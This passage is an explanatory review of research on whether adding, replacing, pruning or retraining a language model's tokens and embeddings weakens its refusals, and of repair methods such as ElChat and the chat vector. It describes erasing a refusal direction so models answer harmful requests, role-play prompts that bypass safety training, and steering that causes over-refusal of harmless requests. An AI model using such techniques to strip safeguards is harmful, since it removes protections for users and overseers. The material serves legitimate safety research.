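# Do embedding and tokenizer changes weaken a language model's refusals, and how can refusals be restored?

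## Tokens, embeddings and refusals: what is changed and what may be lost

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. Companies that release such models as chat assistants first train them on vast amounts of ordinary text, then train them to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a burglary. Many companies also publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and other developers alter them. These developers often change the vocabulary, the fixed list of text pieces that the model works with. They may add pieces so that the model handles Hindi or Amharic more efficiently, or delete pieces its users will never need so that it fits on a phone. They don't intend to change the model's refusals, but few researchers have directly tested whether the refusals survive.

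### One request on its way through a model

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the pieces that a language model handles as single units. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) uses the example request "Hotwire a car", which the tokenizer splits into "Hot", "wire", " a" and " car". Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed, ordered list of merges. This list always produces the same split for a given text, called the canonical tokenization. The vocabulary also allows other splits, such as "H", "ot", "w", "ire", " a", " c", "ar", and the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. Giving the model any split other than the canonical one is called retokenization.

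The chat program wraps the request in a chat template, a format that marks who is speaking. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which each turn starts with a marker and the name of the role, and ends with another marker. The prompt ends where the assistant's reply should begin. The markers are special tokens with their own entries in the vocabulary.

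Each token then selects one row of the input embedding, a table that holds one vector per token. The vectors enter the model body, a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write each layer as two additions to the vector x at a given position:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it)
x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the output head, a matrix that also has one row per token, scores each token by taking the dot product of its row with the final vector. Some models use the same table for the input embedding and the output head. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The first token of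 the reply, which in a refusal is very often the "I" of "I cannot", therefore depends on the final vector at the last token of the chat template.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers teach refusal mostly by example. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on pairs of a request x and a reply y, including some in which the request is harmful and the reply is a refusal. Training lowers the loss −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), which raises the probability π of each reply token, given the request and the reply so far. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that work by Bianchi and colleagues indicates that making about 5% of the pairs refusals of this kind is often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers usually follow this with preference optimization, which pushes the model towards replies that people, or a model standing in for them, rated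 higher.

Safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens of a model's reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. They also compared the two versions' token probabilities along harmful answers and found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens. On this evidence, a refusal depends on the scores of a few common tokens at the start of the reply. Those are small models from 2023 and 2024, and other models may not show the same pattern. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond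 Shallow Alignment*, trained three newer models with three methods each and found that the training method, as well as the data, changes how a model computes a refusal.

Nearly all of this training uses text in its canonical tokenization, and a chat model's requests come inside its template. Wolf and colleagues note that training on the model's own output is an exception, because that output can contain other tokenizations. The loss does not reward refusals outside these conditions, so if the model still refuses there, it is because the training happened to generalize.

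Refusal can be measured inside the model. Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations (the vectors inside the body) for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a refusal direction. When they erased this direction from the activations, the models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused even to list the health benefits of yoga. They took the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction, so the special tokens matter here as well. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 such directions for different kinds of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests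 in nearly the same way. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, also cites Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. The harmfulness signal can remain when the refusal disappears. The refusal direction is therefore best treated as a measure of refusal rather than the whole mechanism.

### What developers change

**Adding tokens.** Vocabulary expansion keeps the old tokens and adds new ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues train a fresh tokenizer on text in the target language, take its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the old vocabulary lacks, and add a row for each to the input embedding and the output head. They then continue pretraining, which means further next-token training on plain text, with up to 250,000 documents per language. In this stage they train the input embedding, the output head, and the top two and bottom two layers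 between them. They drop the chat template during this training because plain text has no speaker roles, and restore it when the model is used.

In a model with 8 billion parameters, vectors of length 4,096 and separate input and output matrices, 10,000 new tokens add 10,000 × 4,096 × 2 = 81.9 million parameters, roughly 1% of the model. But a developer who trains both matrices in full also changes the rows for the old tokens, which hold about 1.05 billion parameters if the old vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, as Llama 3.1's does.

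New rows need starting values, and the common choice is mean initialization: split the new token with the old tokenizer and average the vectors of the pieces. *Adapt-and-Distill* (2021) has the example of "lymphoma", which the old vocabulary splits into "lym", "pho" and "ma". Take a token with just two old pieces, whose vectors are (3, 1) and (1, −3). The new vector is

((3 + 1)/2, (1 − 3)/2) = (2, −1).

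Averaging loses the order of the pieces. It also tends to produce a vector shorter than the ones averaged. Here, the two old vectors have length 3.16 and the new one 2.24. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 ways of initializing the vectors for 25,600 new Hindi tokens in an NVIDIA model. The best method builds each vector from the token's own pieces and corrects its length on the input side. The baseline was a different "mean", the default in a popular software library, which places every new vector near the average of the entire vocabulary. The best method reached a loss similar to the baseline's in less than a sixth of the training steps.

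On the output side, a token's score is a dot product, so averaging the vectors of a new token's pieces gives it the average of their scores. With a final vector of (1, 0), the two old tokens above score 3 and 1, and the new one scores 2. A new token therefore never scores higher than its highest-scoring piece. If the enlarged tokenizer splits a request exactly as before, the model has not been trained since the change, and the program always picks the top-scoring token, the reply will be the same word for word, including any refusal. New tokens can change the reply only if the program picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, because they take some of the probability from the old ones.

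English requests will usually split into the same tokens as before. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) added 8,000 tokens for another language to the Llama 3 tokenizer and repeated this for 70 languages. On average, 99.6% of English test sentences kept their old split. These were ordinary sentences, not harmful requests, but there is no obvious reason why plainly worded requests would split differently. In the target language, the split is meant to change. Joshi and colleagues, for example, reduced Hindi from 1.95 tokens per word to 1.25.

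**Replacing the tokenizer.** In tokenizer transfer, a developer replaces the old tokenizer with a different one. Tokens shared by the two vocabularies can keep their rows, but all others need new vectors in both matrices. The new tokenizer may also split all text differently, including English. Purason and colleagues cite a finding by Dagan and colleagues that a model needs extensive continued pretraining after the replacement to avoid getting worse.

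**Removing tokens.** Developers delete embedding rows, often without any training. Singkul (2026), in *The Vocabulary Tax*, compares two rules for choosing which tokens to keep. Keeping only the writing systems that users need leaves their text split as before, and for every model and language tested, at least 93% of short continuations were identical to the original model's. Keeping only the tokens found in a sample of users' text removes far more rows but splits some new text differently. BPE builds long tokens from shorter ones that may never appear by themselves, and it can't produce the long tokens once the shorter ones are removed. For German text and the Qwen tokenizer, 7.1% of tokens changed, while the usual check reported 2.4%. Singkul fixes most of this by keeping the shorter tokens. The tests covered prediction and reading comprehension but not refusals.

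**Retraining embeddings.** A developer can also train the vectors of existing tokens while the body stays frozen. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, tried this at Liquid AI after doubling a model's vocabulary to about 128,000 tokens. Training only the new vectors worked. When they trained the old vectors as well, the score on a programming test fell from 43.9 to 1.8 and most replies got stuck in loops, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed at 61.3. They think this probably happened because the old vectors already fitted the frozen body and training moved them away from it. Refusals are also generated text, which suggests that a developer who checks only multiple-choice scores could miss their loss.

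**Altering special tokens** changes only a few rows and can happen by accident. During continued pretraining without the chat template, the template's special tokens are never the correct next token, so each training step slightly lowers their scores in the output head. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that this drift weakens the model's ability to follow instructions, and they copy the original rows back afterwards, which takes no training.

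### How researchers count refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that get an answer judged unsafe. Qi and colleagues call this same ratio the harmfulness rate when nobody is attacking the model. Over-refusal, or false refusal, means declining harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. A model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so these figures need to be read together. Meta tuned Llama 3 both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding harmless "borderline" prompts to the training data to keep false refusals down. Stock refusal phrases are part of the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports fewer false refusals from models trained on the reasons for refusing without the stock phrases.

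Each reply can be judged by keywords or by another language model. A keyword judge looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts any reply that contains one as a refusal. This takes little compute, but Arditi and colleagues point out that it does not assess whether the reply is coherent or harmful. A list of English phrases will also miss a refusal in Tamil, which is a problem for models adapted to new languages. A model judge is a language model that classifies the reply. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which Meta built to detect harmful content, and Qi and colleagues used GPT-4.

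Model judges can also be wrong. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions. The model then answered many safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A model that produces nonsense after a vocabulary change may likewise be wrongly rated unsafe. The researchers also found that a judge of refusal and a judge of harm can lead to different conclusions about the same models, so the refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%.

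### Three possible causes

If a model answers a harmful request after a vocabulary change, new token boundaries may be the cause, because they can split the request into tokens or sequences that safety training never covered. New embedding vectors may also be the cause, either because the model body has never received them as input or because their scores compete with those of the refusal tokens. A third possible cause is the training that usually accompanies the change, which alters old weights and contains no refusals. The changes described above combine these causes in different ways.

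| Change | New token boundaries | New or altered vectors | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding tokens | Mostly in the target language | New rows | Usually, often of old weights too |
| Replacing the tokenizer | Possible in every language | All tokens not shared | Usually, and a lot of it |
| Removing tokens by writing system | None in the languages kept | None | None |
| Removing tokens by usage | In some new text | None | None |
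| Retraining embeddings | None | Existing rows | Embeddings only |
| Altering special tokens | Only if the template changes | A few rows | Optional |

Researchers can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Retokenization changes the boundaries but none of the weights. Continued pretraining with the old vocabulary, which Yamaguchi and colleagues ran for comparison, adds no new boundaries or tokens. Testing a model with an enlarged vocabulary before any further training shows the combined effect of boundaries and vectors. Smith and colleagues measured that stage on eight tests of ability: the average fell from 44.7 to 38.9 at the swap, rose to 43.7 after training only the new rows, and reached 48.3 after training the full model. They used a base model without instruction tuning, so the figures don't measure refusals. They add that researchers can't swap the tokenizer of a finished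 chat model while holding everything else constant, because the swap requires repeating the whole adaptation, which has its own side effects. Comparing such a model before and after shows only the combined effect of the three causes.

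## Chat models tested before and after new tokens were added

The most direct published comparison is by Yamaguchi and colleagues, who measured the safety and chat abilities of three chat models before and after vocabulary expansion. They wanted to adapt chat models to languages with almost no training conversations, such as Burmese, for which the multilingual Aya Dataset has only 472 hand-annotated instructions. Their method, ElChat, needs only plain text in the new language. Most of the safety scores rose after the expansion, but none of the safety tests measures whether a model declines harmful requests, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

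### How ElChat works

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in seven languages: Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. The researchers also tested a newer and larger model, Qwen3 14B, in Amharic, Bengali and Telugu. For each model and language, they added 10,000 new tokens to the vocabulary of a separate copy of the model, then continued pretraining it on about 500 million tokens of filtered web text from MADLAD-400. Of the transformer layers, they trained only the first two and last two, so 28 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B kept their original weights.

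As intended, the new tokens made the adapted models generate text in the new languages two to six times as fast. But Yamaguchi and colleagues expected the training on plain text to damage the models' chat abilities, so ElChat follows it with two steps meant to restore them without further training.

**Merging the body.** ElChat mixes each layer of the adapted model with the same layer of the original chat model. The researchers use spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which moves along an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

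W_merged = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] · W_original + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] · W_adapted

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors, and α sets the mix, from 0 (all original) to 1 (all adapted). When the angle is small, the result is almost the same as a weighted average, (1 − α) · W_original + α · W_adapted. For example, a weight of 0.20 in the original model and 0.30 in the adapted model becomes 0.27 at α = 0.7. The plain average gave similar results. For Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the researchers set α to 0.7 in the outermost layers, next to the retrained embeddings, and to 0.5 in the next layers in. For Qwen3 they used 0.9 throughout. The middle layers are identical in both models, so merging doesn't change them.

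**Copying the special tokens.** The input embedding and output head stay out of the merge because the two vocabularies have different sizes. Instead, for every special token x in the chat template, ElChat overwrites the adapted vectors with the original ones:

E_adapted[x] ← E_original[x] and O_adapted[x] ← O_original[x]

where E is the input embedding and O the output head. All other rows, including those for ordinary English words, keep their new values.

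### The chat vector

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared ElChat with the chat vector, a method that Huang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Chat Vector* (2023). It starts from the base model, the version without chat training. The developer subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's, and adds the difference to a base model that has had continued pretraining in the new language:

τ = θ_chat − θ_base
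θ_new = θ_adapted base + τ

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. The chat vector's entry for that weight is the difference, 0.12. If continued pretraining moved the base weight to 0.47, adding 0.12 gives the new chat model a weight of 0.59. The developer needs both the base and chat versions to do this, and some companies publish only one. For example, Microsoft released Phi-4 without a base version, which is one argument for ElChat.

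Huang and colleagues measured something much closer to refusal than the ElChat study did. They adapted Llama 2 13B to Traditional Chinese with 3.1 billion tokens of text, then gave each version 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories, including insults and crime. GPT-3.5 judged the replies, with instructions that a safe reply should reject or disapprove of an unsafe prompt. A base model with continued pretraining and ordinary instruction tuning, but no chat vector, gave unsafe replies to 37.5% of the crime prompts and 66% of the insult prompts. Those rates were 8% and 13.5% when the chat vector replaced the instruction tuning, and 2.5% and 7.5% when the model had both. On 1,000 prompts that used role play to get around the model's safety training, the chat vector alone reduced unsafe replies from 46.6% to 23%.

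Adding weights from an English-centred chat model carried much of its safety behaviour into Chinese. Huang and colleagues report no score for the unmodified chat model on these prompts, so the experiment does not show how much was lost. They also do not describe adding any tokens to their own Chinese model.

Huang and colleagues did apply the method to Chinese-LLaMA, which Cui and colleagues had made by adding Chinese tokens to a Llama model and training it further. With the full chat vector, only 0.5% of replies to crime prompts were unsafe, but only 20.9% of all replies to the safety prompts were in Chinese, and most of the rest were in English. At half strength, 99.9% were in Chinese, but the unsafe share rose from 0.5% to 17% for crime prompts and from 2.5% to 47.5% for insult prompts. The model's safety at full strength may therefore have depended partly on its replying in English, the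 language of most of Llama 2's training. When Huang and colleagues first instruction-tuned the model in Chinese, half the vector was enough to keep unsafe replies to crime prompts at 0.5%, and all of the replies were in Chinese.

### Safety scores in the new languages

Yamaguchi and colleagues used translated versions of three existing safety tests. The table shows their results averaged over the languages, and higher scores are better on every test. "Training only" means continued pretraining on the same kind of text with the old vocabulary, and "expansion" means adding new tokens and continuing pretraining, without any repair.

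| Model | Test | Original chat model | Training only | Expansion | Chat vector | ElChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| | ToxiGen | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| | ImplicitHate | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| | ToxiGen | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
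| | ImplicitHate | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | TruthfulQA | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| | ToxiGen | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| | ImplicitHate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

All three models with new tokens scored higher than the originals on nearly every test. The exception is TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1, where plain expansion lost 14 points and the chat vector lost 11. ElChat gained about one point on that test and was the only one of the three methods whose average never fell below the original's.

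The three tests in this table don't measure refusals. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and the score is the share the model answers correctly. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate are collections of harmless and hateful text about groups of people, and their score reflects how likely the model is to produce the harmless sentences rather than the hateful ones. In these two tests, the model receives no request and writes no reply. A model could do well or badly on all three tests whether or not it refuses requests for help with a burglary.

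The results also suggest that the tests measure something other than safety training. The original chat models, with their safety training intact, have the lowest ToxiGen and ImplicitHate scores in the table, and merging their weights back into the expanded models lowers those models' scores. For Llama 3.1, merging without copying the special tokens lowers the ToxiGen score from 0.20 to 0.16. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute this drop to mixing in the model with the lowest safety scores in these languages. But if the scores reflected learned refusals, the original weights should have raised them.

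Many of the gains more likely came from better knowledge of the language. On Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, the original Qwen2.5 scored 0.35 in Amharic, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. After expansion it scored 0.74, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 0.31 to 0.59. In Bengali, where the original already scored 0.69 on Belebele, the gains were only 0.07 on Belebele and 0.06 on TruthfulQA. Of the seven languages, Amharic had the largest gain on both tests and Bengali the smallest. The effect on refusals is unclear. A model can hardly recognize a harmful request in a language it can't read, so learning the language might make it refuse more often. It would also make any harmful answer more useful.

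The fall on Llama 3.1 is equally hard to interpret. In Gujarati, expansion lowered the TruthfulQA score from 0.46 to 0.06. In Amharic, expansion gave 0.30, and copying back the special tokens without merging raised it to 0.89. The same edit raised Tamil from 0.27 to 0.77. Replacing a few vectors probably changed how the model picks among the answers, since it can't have taught the model which Amharic statements are true. The chat vector also did poorly on other classification tests, so Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect it is less effective on tasks of that kind. They warn that adapted models could "compromise safety in ways not captured by current benchmarks".

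### What happened to instruction following

The same models lost much of their ability to follow instructions in English. IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. GSM8K consists of school math problems, which the researchers presented as a conversation with worked examples.

| Model | Test | Original chat model | Training only | Expansion | Chat vector | ElChat |
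|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| | GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| | GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 14B | IFEval | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| | GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

ElChat recovers part of the loss in every case, and all of it for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. It helps much less with open-ended chat. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each reply with one from GPT-4, the original Llama 3.1 won 34% of the time and the ElChat versions won about 2%. The original Qwen2.5 won 31% of the time and its ElChat versions won 17%.

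These losses are a reason to worry about refusals, but they don't measure refusals directly. Developers teach refusal and instruction following in the same chat format and with the same kind of training, so training that damages one could damage the other. This is an inference, and one could decline without the other. A model that follows instructions less well may also be worse at giving a usable harmful answer.

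The researchers tested the two repairs separately and together on Llama 3.1. With neither repair, the expanded model scored 0.34 on IFEval. Copying only the special tokens left the score at 0.34, merging alone raised it to 0.39, and using both raised it to 0.47. The corresponding GSM8K scores were 0.33, 0.40, 0.37 and 0.58. On both benchmarks, the combined gain was much larger than the sum of the separate gains. One possible reason is that the original special-token vectors are useful only if the layers that process them are still close to the original layers. Copying the special tokens might also help restore refusals, because Arditi and colleagues found that the signal for refusing is measurable at the template tokens just before the reply, but the ElChat experiments don't test this.

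### How much is due to the new tokens

The "training only" models help to separate the effect of the new tokens from the effect of the training that comes with them. With Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the IFEval score fell slightly further without new tokens than with them, so continued pretraining on plain text was enough to cause that loss. On GSM8K, however, both models scored 16 points lower with new tokens than without. A later section covers the loss of refusals through training alone.

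With Qwen3, most of the damage appeared only when the vocabulary changed. Training alone lowered IFEval from 0.65 to 0.61 and left GSM8K at 0.83. With new tokens added, IFEval was 0.55 and GSM8K was 0.68. Much of the GSM8K difference comes from the Telugu model, which scored 0.86 without new tokens and 0.51 with them. Three languages are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that newer models may tolerate continued pretraining well and still get worse when the vocabulary changes.

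Adding Telugu tokens hurt English mathematics even though English text is still split into mostly the same tokens, possibly because the models wrote part of their answers in the wrong language. When the researchers asked the Qwen2.5 models to translate into English, the ElChat versions drew 95% of their output from the old vocabulary, while the other versions with new tokens drew at most 71%. English needs only the old tokens, so the other versions were probably writing partly in another language. After training, a new token can score higher than the old token that the chat model would have chosen. The same could happen at the start of a refusal, where a few common tokens strongly influence whether the model refuses. The experiments did not test refusals, so this remains a hypothesis.

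The comparison also has two weaknesses. First, the researchers trained each model on 500 million tokens, which cover more text when the vocabulary fits the language better, so the models with new tokens may have been trained on more Telugu or Amharic text than the ones without. Second, the ToxiGen and ImplicitHate scores depend on the likelihood a model assigns to a sentence, which it computes token by token. Splitting the sentence differently can change that likelihood even if the model's bias for or against the content has not changed. This could explain some of the rise in Qwen3's ToxiGen score, which stayed at 0.11 after training alone but reached 0.26 after vocabulary expansion.

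For Llama 3.1, the models without new tokens are a poor control, particularly on multiple-choice tests. Their TruthfulQA scores range from 0.00 in Amharic and Tamil to 0.94 in Sinhala, and their average on the Belebele reading test is 0.30, close to guessing. These problems aren't visible in the first table's average of 0.46, which can't be used to judge how the new tokens affected truthfulness.

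### Later tests of safety in English

Some of the same researchers have two other relevant studies, one on vocabulary expansion, which first appeared as a preprint in 2024, and a later one that includes safety tests. In the first, *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs*, Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras (2026) looked for the best way to add tokens with only 30,000 sentences in the new language, aiming for faster output and competitive task performance.

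The study that comes closer to measuring refusals does not describe adding new tokens. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of OLMo 2 Instruct, an open chat model, on 200 million tokens of plain text in each of five languages: Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. They then ran the Tülu 3 safety suite in English. The suite is mostly harmful requests that a model should decline, plus harmless ones it should answer.

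Training all of the weights lowered the average English safety score from 0.851 to 0.797 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.821 to 0.737 for the 13-billion-parameter model. The lowest score was 0.657, for the larger model trained on Hausa. Instruction following declined more, with IFEval scores falling from 0.675 to 0.456 for the smaller model and from 0.763 to 0.448 for the larger one. These models therefore kept most of their measured safety in English while losing about a third or more of their IFEval score. The average safety score doesn't show whether its decline came from answering harmful requests or from declining harmless ones.

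The safety score also fell further with more training. For Igbo and the smaller model, it dropped from 0.851 to 0.835 after 20 million tokens, and to 0.816 after 200 million.

The researchers' remedy is to protect part of the model before training starts. They run 500 examples from the original instruction data through the model and score each weight in the body by its size and by the strength of the input it receives:

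s_ij = |θ_ij| · ‖X_j‖

The method adds up the scores in each column of a weight matrix, freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals, and trains the rest. This kept the safety score at 0.850 for the smaller model and 0.805 for the larger one. Freezing the same number of columns at random gave 0.835 and 0.783. Much of the benefit for the smaller model therefore came from changing fewer weights. The examples need not come from the model's own training data. In a test on Igbo, using the public instruction set Alpaca gave a score of 0.849, compared with 0.851 using the original data.

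This method lets the input embedding and output head change, and Yamaguchi and colleagues trained both in full. The smaller model still kept almost all of its safety score. So retraining the vectors of existing tokens doesn't necessarily weaken safety in English, at least when much of the rest of the model stays fixed. The result doesn't directly apply to vocabulary expansion, where the new rows start from estimated values and compete with the old ones for every token of the reply.

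## Replacing the whole tokenizer of an instruction-tuned model

Unlike vocabulary expansion, which keeps every old token and splits most English text as before, tokenizer transfer can remove old tokens and split English text differently. A chat model may then receive an English request as tokens it has never seen, and many of its embedding vectors are new. Developers accept this because sharing a vocabulary lets them average two models' predictions, or have a small model draft text for a large one to check. Researchers have measured how transfer affects knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after a transfer, so all the evidence on refusals is indirect.

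### Building vectors for the new tokens

Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, moved the Llama 3 tokenizer into Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model. The two vocabularies share about 71,000 tokens, roughly 54% of the total, and these keep their old vectors. The simplest way to create vectors for the other tokens is mean initialization, which averages the vectors of a token's old pieces. But this leaves out useful information from the donor model, which the new tokenizer comes from and which already has a vector for every new token.

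The donor's vectors can't go straight into the receiving model, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different vector length. Goddard and Fernandes Neto instead describe each new token as a weighted sum of a few shared tokens in the donor, then compute the same sum with the receiving model's vectors:

e_t(donor) ≈ Σ αⱼ · eⱼ(donor)
e_t(new) = Σ αⱼ · eⱼ(receiving)

Here t is the new token, j runs over at most k shared tokens, and αⱼ is the weight of token j. Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the shared tokens one at a time. It first picks the token whose vector has the largest dot product with the target vector, ignoring the sign. After each pick, it finds the best weights for all the tokens chosen so far, subtracts their weighted sum from the target and repeats the search on what remains.

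Suppose the donor's vector for the new token is (1, 2), and three shared tokens have the vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (0, 1). The dot products are 1, 2.2 and 2, so the algorithm picks b with a weight of 2.2. This leaves

(1, 2) − 2.2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24).

The dot products of this remainder with a and c are −0.32 and 0.24, so the next pick is a. With both tokens available, the best weights are 2.5 for b and −0.5 for a, which reproduce (1, 2) exactly. If the receiving model's vectors are a = (2, 0, 2) and b = (0, 2, 2), the new token gets

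2.5 · (0, 2, 2) − 0.5 · (2, 0, 2) = (−1, 5, 4).

In a real decomposition with k = 8, the Portuguese word "várias" ("several") in the Qwen 2.5 vocabulary is mostly a mixture of "varias", "varios" and "diversas", with a small negative weight on "Brief". The weights carry over if the two models' embeddings are roughly rotated copies of each other, because rotating a weighted sum is the same as summing the rotated vectors with the same weights. Goddard and Fernandes Neto do not prove that this holds and rely on their results as evidence.

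Those results are uneven. With k = 64, Mistral NeMo's MMLU score fell only from 64.5% to 62.2%, but its GSM8K score fell from 55.9% to 14.6%. The likely cause is that Mistral NeMo's original tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while the Llama 3 tokenizer groups up to three digits into a token. The altered models often gave single-digit answers to problems that needed longer ones. When the researchers moved the Mistral NeMo tokenizer into Qwen 2.5 7B, which also splits numbers into single digits, GSM8K fell only from 82.6% to 78.0%. An ability that depends on particular tokens can therefore drop sharply while general knowledge barely changes. Refusals also depend on particular tokens, the first few in the reply, but those are common English tokens that most vocabularies share, so it is unclear whether refusals are as fragile as arithmetic.

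In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024) train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to produce vectors for the new tokens. It splits each new token with the old tokenizer, looks up the old vectors of the pieces and passes them through a few transformer layers. It then returns one vector for the input embedding and one for the output head. This resembles mean initialization, but the hypernetwork learns how to combine the pieces and can use their order.

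To make the hypernetwork work for any tokenizer, the researchers train it on thousands of random ones. At each step they:

1. count the substrings in a pool of texts, add random noise to the counts and keep the top scorers as a vocabulary,
2. have the hypernetwork predict vectors for that vocabulary,
3. insert the vectors into the language model, whose body stays frozen, and measure how well it predicts the next token,
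4. adjust the hypernetwork to lower that loss, plus a penalty for moving shared tokens far from their original vectors.

After this one-off training, a new tokenizer needs no further training at all.

Their experiments also cast doubt on copying the vectors of shared tokens. They kept GPT-2's vocabulary but changed the rule for choosing among possible ways to split text. The model's prediction error rose from 0.930 to 1.005 bits per character with the original vectors, but only from 0.919 to 0.964 with the hypernetwork's vectors. The same token can appear in different contexts under a different tokenizer, so its old vector may no longer be the best. This could apply to the tokens that open a refusal, even when they exist in both vocabularies.

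Another approach is to learn the new vectors while the body stays frozen. Han, Eriguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Adapters for Altering LLM Vocabularies*, write the new embedding table as a product:

E_new = A · E_old

Each row of the matrix A, which the researchers call an adapter, holds the weights for building one new token from all the old ones. For a token that both tokenizers share, the row starts with a 1 in that token's column and 0 elsewhere. For a token that the old tokenizer splits into m pieces, the row starts with 1/m for each piece, which is the same as mean initialization. Next-token training then adjusts only A. After training, the researchers multiply out the product and discard A. They tested the method on the base version of Mistral 7B, which has no chat training, so the test can't show whether the method preserves it.

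Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenizer-Aware Cross-Lingual Adaptation of Decoder-Only LLMs through Embedding Relearning and Swapping*, train the new embeddings directly while keeping the model's other weights frozen. Across 96 languages, this improved the model by up to 20% and worked nearly as well as retraining all the weights, with less loss of the original abilities. Freezing is attractive for safety because it preserves whatever the chat model's layers learned about refusing, and a developer can undo the change by restoring the old tokenizer and embeddings. But the layers can only act on the vectors they receive, so preserving them does not guarantee that the model will refuse.

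### Using the original model as a teacher

The methods above look for vectors that the model can interpret or that help it predict text. Distillation instead trains the changed model to imitate the original. This is difficult because the two models assign probabilities to different tokens, so a developer can't compare the probabilities one by one.

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) solves this by comparing stretches of text. Both models read the same text, each with its own tokenizer. The method finds the stretches that begin and end at a token boundary in both versions, and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens inside each stretch. Training then pulls the student's result, p_S, towards the teacher's, p_T:

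L = Σ [ f(p_T ‖ p_S) + f(1 − p_T ‖ 1 − p_S) ]

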